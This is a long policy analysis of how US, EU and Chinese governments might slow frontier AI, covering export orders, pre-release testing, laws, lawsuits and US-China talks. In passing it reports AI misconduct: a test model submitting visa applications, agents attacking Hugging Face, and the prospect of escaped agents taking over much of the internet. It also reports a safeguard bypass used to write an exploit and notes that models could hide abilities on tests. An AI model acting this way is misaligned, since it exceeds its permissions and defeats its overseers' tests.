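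Some of those staff wanted a longer slowdown. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown by developers and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to automate AI research fully and safely. If its incidents get worse, OpenAI will presumably pause for longer, but a government that believed it was in a race might press the company not to.

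### Why doubt can restrain a government, and progress can tempt it

A government has less reason to race towards something that may not be possible. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crash programme costs 100 and raises a country's chance of being first by 20 percentage points, and that being first is worth 2,000. If officials see a 10% chance that anyone can build general AI in the next few years, the programme's expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.2 × 2,000 = 40, which is less than its cost. The programme breaks even at 25%, and at 50% the expected benefit is 200, twice the cost.

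Doubts about the technology ended Germany's effort to build an atomic bomb but not the American one, because the US government could not tell that Germany had given up. Such doubts therefore restrain a government most when it can see that its rival shares them.

Visible progress removes the restraint, because a programme that wasn't worth funding when officials put its chance of success at 10% may be worth funding at 50%, even if the prize is the same. In Abraham and colleagues' model, restraint also becomes harder to sustain as a breakthrough gets closer. METR's time horizons are public, so officials in Washington and Beijing can follow the progress. Cotra reports that Anthropic, in the documents for its share sale, told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk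 Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

A Chinese official who reads these documents learns that an American company has sped up, but not how, because Anthropic redacted the details. The news could alarm the official, who would have too little information to tell if the alarm was mistaken. Progress also makes the dangers easier to see, as it did for Pachocki, and a government that took them seriously might grow more cautious as general AI approached, but Trump had heard warnings about them by September and dismissed them.

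A government would also race differently if it thought the finish was near. If officials expect the decisive moment in 2027, a new chip factory would open too late to help. They could still take chips from other users, put several companies' researchers on one project, or shorten the safety tests, which is the quickest and cheapest option.

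## National-security review and secrecy

A government that thinks a model threatens national security can also extend testing or keep the finished model from its users. American officials did both in 2026. Their powers mostly cover who may have a model and when, and barely limit what a company may build for its own use.

### Where security officials can cause delay

Testing before release is the newest check. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq.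 The order rules out any compulsory licence, but according to Mondaq the scheme will probably be nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny.

| Check | Who decides | Under what power | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The NSA's director chooses the models | The June 2026 order, which is voluntary | Up to 30 days |
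| Limits on who may use a model | Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act of 2018, though lawyers dispute this | Immediate effect; 18 days in Anthropic's case |
| Clearance for secret work | The agency that wants the work done | Presidential orders on classified information | About eight months for top secret in early 2025 |
| Foreign employees' access to controlled technology | Commerce Department | The same export law | Normally up to 90 days for a licence |
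| Protection of model weights | Mainly the company | No general federal standard | Years to reach the highest level |
| Foreign investment in American companies | A committee led by the Treasury, then the president | Defense Production Act | 45 days, or about 105 if the case goes to the president |

Most AI researchers don't need a security clearance, because their work isn't classified. More will need one as companies do more work for the security services. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reportedly placed half a dozen engineers at the NSA to work on offensive cyber operations.

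The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put model weights (a model's learned parameters) on the list of controlled exports. Companies therefore mostly choose how strictly to protect their weights. Strict protection slows development because fewer researchers can work directly with the best model.

Investment review probably delays the leading American developers least. They can raise enormous sums at home, and a three-month wait for one foreign investor's money would rarely delay a training run.

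### The order that shut down Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected partners, for use in defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

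The government learned of this, and on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

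The danger may have been small. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and every model it tested, including China's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If Anthropic is right, the order kept foreigners from an ability that a Chinese company already offered them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It also says that government testers found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. It warned at the time that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments", LBC reported.

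Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence. The process involves no public notice or hearing, so the letter can take effect the same day. The department cited its power to impose temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and its power to control goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

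Neither power fits well. The second concerns particular countries, but the letter also applied to Canadians and Germans. The larger problem is that export law covers the release of technology, and it is doubtful that someone who reads a model's answers has received any. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users never see a model's weights or source code, and that the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could answer that access gives away some of the technology because users can distil a model from its replies. But the same rules let companies show finished software to foreign employees in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

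A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June. On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. That left a court only a week to decide whether the order was legal.

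In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with the tests, and computing power for research.

Eighteen days is about a fifth of the lead that the best closed models had over Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December. Anthropic lost sales in that time, but there is little sign that its research suffered much. The order could have done more harm to research because, for two weeks, it applied to foreign employees as well as customers. A company that depends on foreign researchers could hardly work normally for long if they were barred from its best model. No other American measure so far has interfered as much with a laboratory's internal work.

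On 26 June another developer, apparently OpenAI, said that at the government's request it would first release its next models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Later that month, Google released a cybersecurity model that it had first given to officials. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a bill requiring approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". The scheme is formally voluntary, but every developer has seen what the Commerce Department can do by letter.

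### The government's testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests unreleased models for security risks. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving it access. The June order then gave the NSA's director the power to decide which models need a closer look. CAISI still does technical work and tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable.

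The position of the US center for AI safety has since weakened. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny office that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and whose staff were reporting to the White House. A president could pressure such an office to pass a model quickly to stay ahead of China, or to delay reviewing a model from a company the president had quarrelled with.

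The testing rules are secret too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finished them in August but had still not published them in September. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that McGuire called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". There is a case for hiding the test questions, since a developer could train a model to hide its abilities on them, but it's harder to see why the procedure has to be secret.

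### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and that its members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The force deals with AI in general, not only superintelligence.

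The Super Intelligence Force's charter, adopted on 15 October 2026, gave it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force commissioned a study of cyberattacks, biological dangers and control of models, and discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is building a system for companies to warn the government of hacks, bypassed safeguards and other incidents. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

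The force has since given six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). These steps are based on an accord that AI company heads signed in September and that Trump calls "morally binding". An auditor might find a reason to stop a training run, but the accord would not legally oblige the company to stop.

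### How China guards its researchers and companies

China's government also reviews models before the public gets them. Since August 2023, companies have had to register chatbots and similar services with the internet regulator, which checks them mainly for political content. The rules exempt research and internal use, so a Chinese developer can keep improving a model while it waits for approval.

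China relies more than the United States on restricting the travel of people who work in AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans before leaving and describe their meetings when they returned. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

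Foreign buyers face similar obstacles. In December 2025 Meta agreed to pay more than $2 billion for Manus, an AI agent developer whose Chinese founders had moved it from Beijing to Singapore. China's Commerce Ministry began examining the sale in January, and in April the planning commission ordered the companies to undo it. Moving a company abroad therefore does not necessarily exempt it from Chinese review. An ordinary Chinese security review takes up to 45 working days, and a special review adds 60 or more.

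These limits stop some knowledge from leaving China, but they also stop some from entering. A country that is behind gains more from foreign conferences, colleagues and investors than the leader does, so strict travel rules may slow China more than they protect it. The rules could also discourage ambitious researchers from returning to China if they doubt they could leave again.

### Slower releases, but not necessarily slower research

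A developer has no reason to stop research during a 30-day review, because its staff can use the finished model to help build the next one while officials test it. The company then loses sales and customers' feedback but hardly any research time. New frontier models appear about every four months on average, according to Goldstein, so if a developer did stop all research during the review, each cycle would take 150 days instead of 120, and progress would slow by a fifth.

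Review might even lengthen the leader's lead. Rivals can't distil a model until they can use it, so delaying its release by a month also delays copying by a month. To slow development itself, officials would have to test models before a company uses them internally. The June order doesn't provide for that, but one of the bills in Congress does.

A longer wait also means that the best existing model is more often one outsiders haven't seen. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's remark that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". In Fudenberg and Koh's model, longer concealment makes restraint harder to sustain. Chinese officials know that the NSA, which attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones, may get a powerful model weeks before the public does. They can't tell whether the agency is testing the model or using it, so even a precautionary review can worsen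 the security dilemma.

Secrecy does have a defensive use, however. In the collection edited at RAND, the political scientist Karl Mueller lists ways to discourage an attack on a country's AI projects, as Kreps and colleagues report. A government can hide and harden its facilities so that an attack would probably fail, or it can reassure its rival by being open. Doing both is difficult. A government might still publish its test results while hiding model weights, methods and locations. When CAISI stopped publishing, it gave up that reassurance without obviously making any model safer from theft.

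### Would a government-run programme be faster?

Some Americans want the government to go much further and run a crash programme, as the congressional commission on China proposed in 2024. The strongest argument that this would speed up AI development is that a single project could pool chips. Suppose, with invented figures, that four companies each have a quarter of the country's frontier computing power. Together they could train a model with four times as much computing power as any one of them could use alone. The largest training runs grow about 4.2-fold a year, so pooling would bring that fourfold increase forward by nearly twelve months (ln 4 / ln 4.2 years). Officials could also speed up permits for power lines and pay for training runs that no investor would fund.

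That gain comes only once, and the companies now use many of those chips to serve paying customers. The government would have to replace the lost revenue or leave the chips where they are.

Bureaucracy would cause delays at the start. If the work became secret, thousands of people would need clearances, which took about eight months each in 2025, and many foreign researchers might never get one. If a third of the staff had to leave, the search for better methods would slow by about 18%, assuming that labour and computing power matter equally to research, as in Cotra's simplified calculation. This estimate treats researchers as interchangeable, but the people with the best judgement about what to try next could be among those who left. Others might resign because they did not want to work for the military.

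Nationalizing AI companies would also face legal obstacles. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. Congress could give a president that authority over AI companies, but the Constitution would require fair payment, which would be enormous for companies of this size. A government in a hurry would more likely sign large contracts with the companies and leave them in private hands.

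The Manhattan Project shows that a state programme can move extremely fast, but it had few private rivals to displace. A state AI programme would have to take over companies that are already moving quickly, so it would probably slow American development for the first year or so and might speed it up afterwards. Much of the benefit would come too late if general AI is only two years away, but with ten years to go, the money and pooled chips could matter a great deal.

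A single project would also end the competition between American companies, which causes much of the present haste. Its managers could use a lead over China to test more carefully without losing customers to a competitor. But they would answer to officials who had justified the programme by the need to win, and Chinese leaders would have much better evidence that the United States was racing.

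## Regulation and public opposition

A government that leaves AI development in private hands can still slow it by passing laws. Most such laws now in force require frontier developers to test their models and report the results, but hardly any impose a delay.

### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever their developers are based. Its strictest duties apply to models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, a level that frontier models have generally exceeded since GPT-4 in 2023. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, even if training is still under way. It must also test the model for serious dangers and reduce them, secure the model's weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine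 a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or make it restrict or withdraw a model.

None of this requires a permit. The act also exempts research and development on a model before it goes on sale, so a company can train and study a new model without waiting for EU regulators. A company that finds the duties slow to meet can sell elsewhere first. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, four months later than in the United States and Britain, because of questions about privacy. There is no sign that the delay slowed Google's research.

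California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, but they don't have to wait for a response. Few other laws cover internal use, although that is where AI speeds up AI research. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI earns in ten minutes. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

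There is no comparable federal law. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed writing recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The same week, two members of the House put forward a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. If Congress copied California's rules, companies would have one set of paperwork instead of several, which might save them a little time.

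Of the three, only China requires companies to get approval before releasing a chatbot, through compulsory registration. Under its national standard for generative AI, developers also should not train on a data source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful, a category that includes politically forbidden material. This rule adds work for Chinese developers but does not limit how capable their models may become.

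| Law | Can it delay training? | Can it delay release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Somewhat, while the developer assesses risks. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn. |
| California's SB 53 | No | Hardly, since reports are due at release |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | Hardly |
| China's rules on generative AI | Slightly, through limits on data | Yes, until the service is registered |

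### The White House Accord

President Trump responded to a series of AI hacking incidents with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), OpenAI (Greg Brockman), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), xAI (Elon Musk), Google (Sundar Pichai) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg). According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which gives most of the text, each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

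1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

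The first layer applies during training, so a company could find something that leads it to stop. But the accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, and no penalty for continuing. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accept that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and promise to carry them out either way.

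An AI company that breaks a public commitment could still face legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat the breach as deceiving customers. But the commission would have to choose to bring a case, and Trump has told the companies to police themselves.

The people involved disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Even Amodei, who had just called for slower development, spoke of a race, saying "we can win safely" if everyone worked with the president (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

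### Would regulation hand the race to China?

Opponents of regulation often argue that it would make America lose the AI race with China. Scott Alexander tried to calculate the effect in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2025. He started from the estimate that America had about ten times as much compute as China, which he thought put it one to two years ahead. He then estimated what the leading safety bills would cost. These bills, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, mainly asked large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties.

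Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already ran such tests, had yearly budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work. He expected training GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1%. He added another 1% for the demands he expected next, outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these would reduce America's tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold.

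If the largest training runs grow 4.2-fold a year, a 2% difference in compute equals about five days of growth. Chip exports matter far more. Alexander cites a forecast that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued, and about twice as much if American companies could sell China their advanced chips. He also thinks safety rules might help the United States, since better security keeps out Chinese spies and location tracking would expose smugglers.

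The 1% estimate depends heavily on the price of a training run. If GPT-6 cost $2.5 billion to train, the same tests would add 1%, and the tenfold allowance for delay and complexity would raise that to 10%. Alexander concedes that he could be wrong by that much and that there might eventually be ten such rules. Ten rules that each added 10% would together make training 2.6 times as expensive, equivalent to a delay of about eight months. That is longer than the three to seven months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones.

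More seriously, he treats delay as a monetary cost. A three-month wait for approval delays developers by three months even if the paperwork costs almost nothing. Suppose American developers had to wait 90 days before using each new model, even internally, and could do no research in the meantime. New models now appear about every 120 days, so each cycle would take 210 days and American progress would slow to 57% of its former pace, a loss of about five months a year. In practice, developers would keep working on other things during the wait, so the loss would be smaller.

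| Rule for American developers only | Assumption | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and disclosure | Adds 2% to the cost of training | About 5 days |
| Ten costly rules | Each adds 10% | About 8 months |
| Approval before any use | 90 days per model, with no research meanwhile | About 5 months every year |
| A complete halt | Lasts a year | 12 months |

In 2025 Alexander could reasonably say that hardly anyone was asking for the stricter rules, and that most people who wanted a pause wanted China to pause too. Many campaigners still want China included. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI. But Congress now has a bill that would require approval before release, and a group of non-profits has asked a court to freeze American development whatever China does.

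The laws now in force would not cause China to win the race. A long delay that binds only American companies plausibly could, though China might gain less than the full length of the delay, because its developers learn from American models and would have less to copy. The EU's rules are less one-sided, since a Chinese company that sells a frontier model in Europe has the same duties as an American one. Enforcing those duties would be much harder for a model that anyone can download.

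### What Americans tell pollsters

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll published on 8 October 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both parties said too fast. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In one of them, a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That figure includes people with only mild concern, so it doesn't mean that 73% expect a disaster.

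In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Keeping the rules got 80% support, and faster development got 9%. But the question combined safety with data security, which is popular for its own reasons, and it did not mention a foreign rival. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might still want to stay ahead of China, so support might be a good deal lower for a rule that would let China overtake the United States.

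People can also hold a view for years without voting on it. The 2026 elections were the first large test of whether they would.

### The elections and the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, chatbots used by children, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the industry's campaign groups did poorly, and groups that wanted more safety rules did well. A member of Congress might reasonably conclude that opposing the industry is now fairly safe.

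In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. These don't need the president's signature and could reveal information that companies have kept private. Passing a law would be harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and if Trump vetoed one, two thirds of both houses would have to vote to override him. Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026), although earlier that month he had said he didn't mind guardrails.

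Laws addressing the issues that moved voters would not necessarily slow general AI. A company can keep children off its chatbot and pay more for its electricity without changing a training run. Fear of China could also shape whatever Congress passes. Newsweek reported in September that competition with China was producing unusually broad agreement in Congress on AI legislation, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

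### Opposition to data centres

Residents can sometimes stop a data centre without Congress, because local officials decide on zoning and permits. Residents object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills more often than to AI itself. According to Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these disputes, opponents delayed or, less often, blocked $98 billion worth of American projects in the second quarter of 2025. By September 2026, Newsweek was describing a nationwide backlash that forced candidates to address an unfamiliar issue.

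Developers will spend some of that money on the same building elsewhere, so the total overstates the compute they lose. The effect is also delayed, because a data centre takes one to three years to build. A project that residents defeated in 2026 would mostly have supplied compute in 2027 to 2029. Local opposition will therefore have done little to delay general AI if it arrives by 2028. If it takes until the 2030s, a steady loss of sites could matter a great deal, because the United States is already short of places with enough power, while China would not lose any sites.

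### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their evidence includes recent cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that AI might destroy humanity.

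The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence. When the report appeared, the day after the filing, no court had ruled and no company had filed a response.

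The plaintiffs have a difficult case. No statute expressly forbids building AGI, so they have to persuade a judge that existing law does. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have also had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. An advocacy group can sometimes meet this test by showing that it spent its own resources fighting the practice. If the plaintiffs won an order, the companies would appeal at once and ask to keep working during the appeal.

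A court-ordered freeze is therefore unlikely, but it would affect the race more than any law now in force. It would bind five American companies and no Chinese ones, so Chinese developers could catch up or pull ahead if it lasted longer than the American companies' lead of three to seven months. Even if the suit fails, company heads who see a plaintiff quote their warnings in court may give fewer of them, which would leave the public and foreign governments less informed about the dangers.

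### Is there similar pressure in China?

The Chinese public seems much more favourable to AI than the American public. In a 2024 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos interviewed people online, and its Chinese sample was more urban, educated and prosperous than the country as a whole. Some Chinese respondents may also have been wary of criticising a technology the government promotes. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole 44-point gap. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a later edition covering 32 countries, again found more excitement in Asia and more nervousness in North America.

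Chinese people who object have fewer ways to slow anything down. They cannot vote out the government, and the Party controls the courts and censors organised criticism. Street protests have worked against some local projects. In 2007, for example, residents of Xiamen got a chemical plant moved elsewhere. But the government has encouraged companies to build data centres in thinly populated western provinces, where fewer people live nearby to object.

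Threats to jobs are the most likely cause of public opposition in China. In 2024 taxi drivers in Wuhan complained that driverless cars were taking their passengers. The Chinese government wants AI in almost every industry by 2030, so such complaints could spread, and Chinese leaders take unrest seriously. They might slow the use of AI in some trades, but that would not delay research on more capable models.

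If China's leaders became frightened of AI, they could stop a training run much faster than Congress could, because no court or opposition party would block them. American campaigners can do little to bring that about except persuade the US government to raise the matter with Beijing.

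## Agreements to slow down, and how they could be checked and enforced

The American and Chinese governments have begun talks on AI, though so far not about slowing it down. Trump and Xi agreed to start the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to The Standard. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first session in New York during trade negotiations, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Earlier talks under President Biden ended after a single meeting in Geneva in May 2024.

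Trump and Xi formally established the dialogue at their Washington summit later in September and added a channel for reporting AI incidents. Each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
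| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two texts are so similar that negotiators probably settled most of the wording together. The White House also announced that both countries would call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but Chinese officials kept writing "AI". Neither text limits what either country may build.

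The incident channel could still prevent a disaster. Suppose a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an American laboratory and broke into Chinese banks. Officials in Beijing might mistake this for an American attack, and a prompt warning could stop them from retaliating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before such a crisis. But neither government has publicly defined what counts as an incident. As of mid-November, they also had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

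The two sides also seem to want different things from the talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out a more ambitious agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then on which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and what should follow if it doesn't. People close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that there had been too little time for such details in September, so they would have to wait for November.

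### What happened in November

Bessent said on 10 November that the next meeting between Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The presidents met on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The account does not mention a session of the dialogue or the channel. Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in Caixin on 24 November, still described the next session as scheduled for that month. Neither government seems to have announced one since. The November round was therefore either delayed or held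 only as part of the presidents' meeting, and it has produced no published rules.

Bessent did announce one agreement between the presidents, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said they agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second promise is weaker, since it would allow a drone to choose its own targets in a skirmish. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Both agreements concern how armies use AI and would not slow its development.

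Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Abiri would like the two governments to move on to what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because incident reports come only after something has gone wrong.

### Proposals for slowing down

The strictest well-known proposal is a statement published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI. The ban would allow work on less powerful AI to continue. The statement works better as a description of what the signatories want than as the text of a treaty, because it doesn't specify who would decide when a system is about to become superintelligent or when scientists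 have reached a consensus.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting a slowdown. They know the technology through their work, and many own shares that could lose value as a result, so it's hard to dismiss them as outsiders or as promoting their employers' products.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would keep training models but slow the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up. He says he changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also convinced him that a similar group of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

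Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to show the failures researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in interesting ways, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

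1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow AI development. It has since released Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model. Amodei says parts of the second step are legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, and a joint promise to delay better models could look like such an agreement.

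In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggested five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and would pace development as a whole. Amodei says Anthropic has taken voluntary first steps towards all five. The speed limits would affect a race most directly, since they would apply when a short lead could grow into a very large one. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also wants to keep export controls while seeking an agreement with China.

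Those last two aims conflict. If American developers slow down a little and China still can't buy the best chips, China has to accept that it will probably stay behind. Chinese officials would have good reason to ask for chips in return for restraint, and if they got them, China could advance much faster if the agreement collapsed.

### A limit on capability, and how to measure it

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would rise over time, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each level. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

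Such an agreement needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives each possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the words that actually came next, its perplexity is

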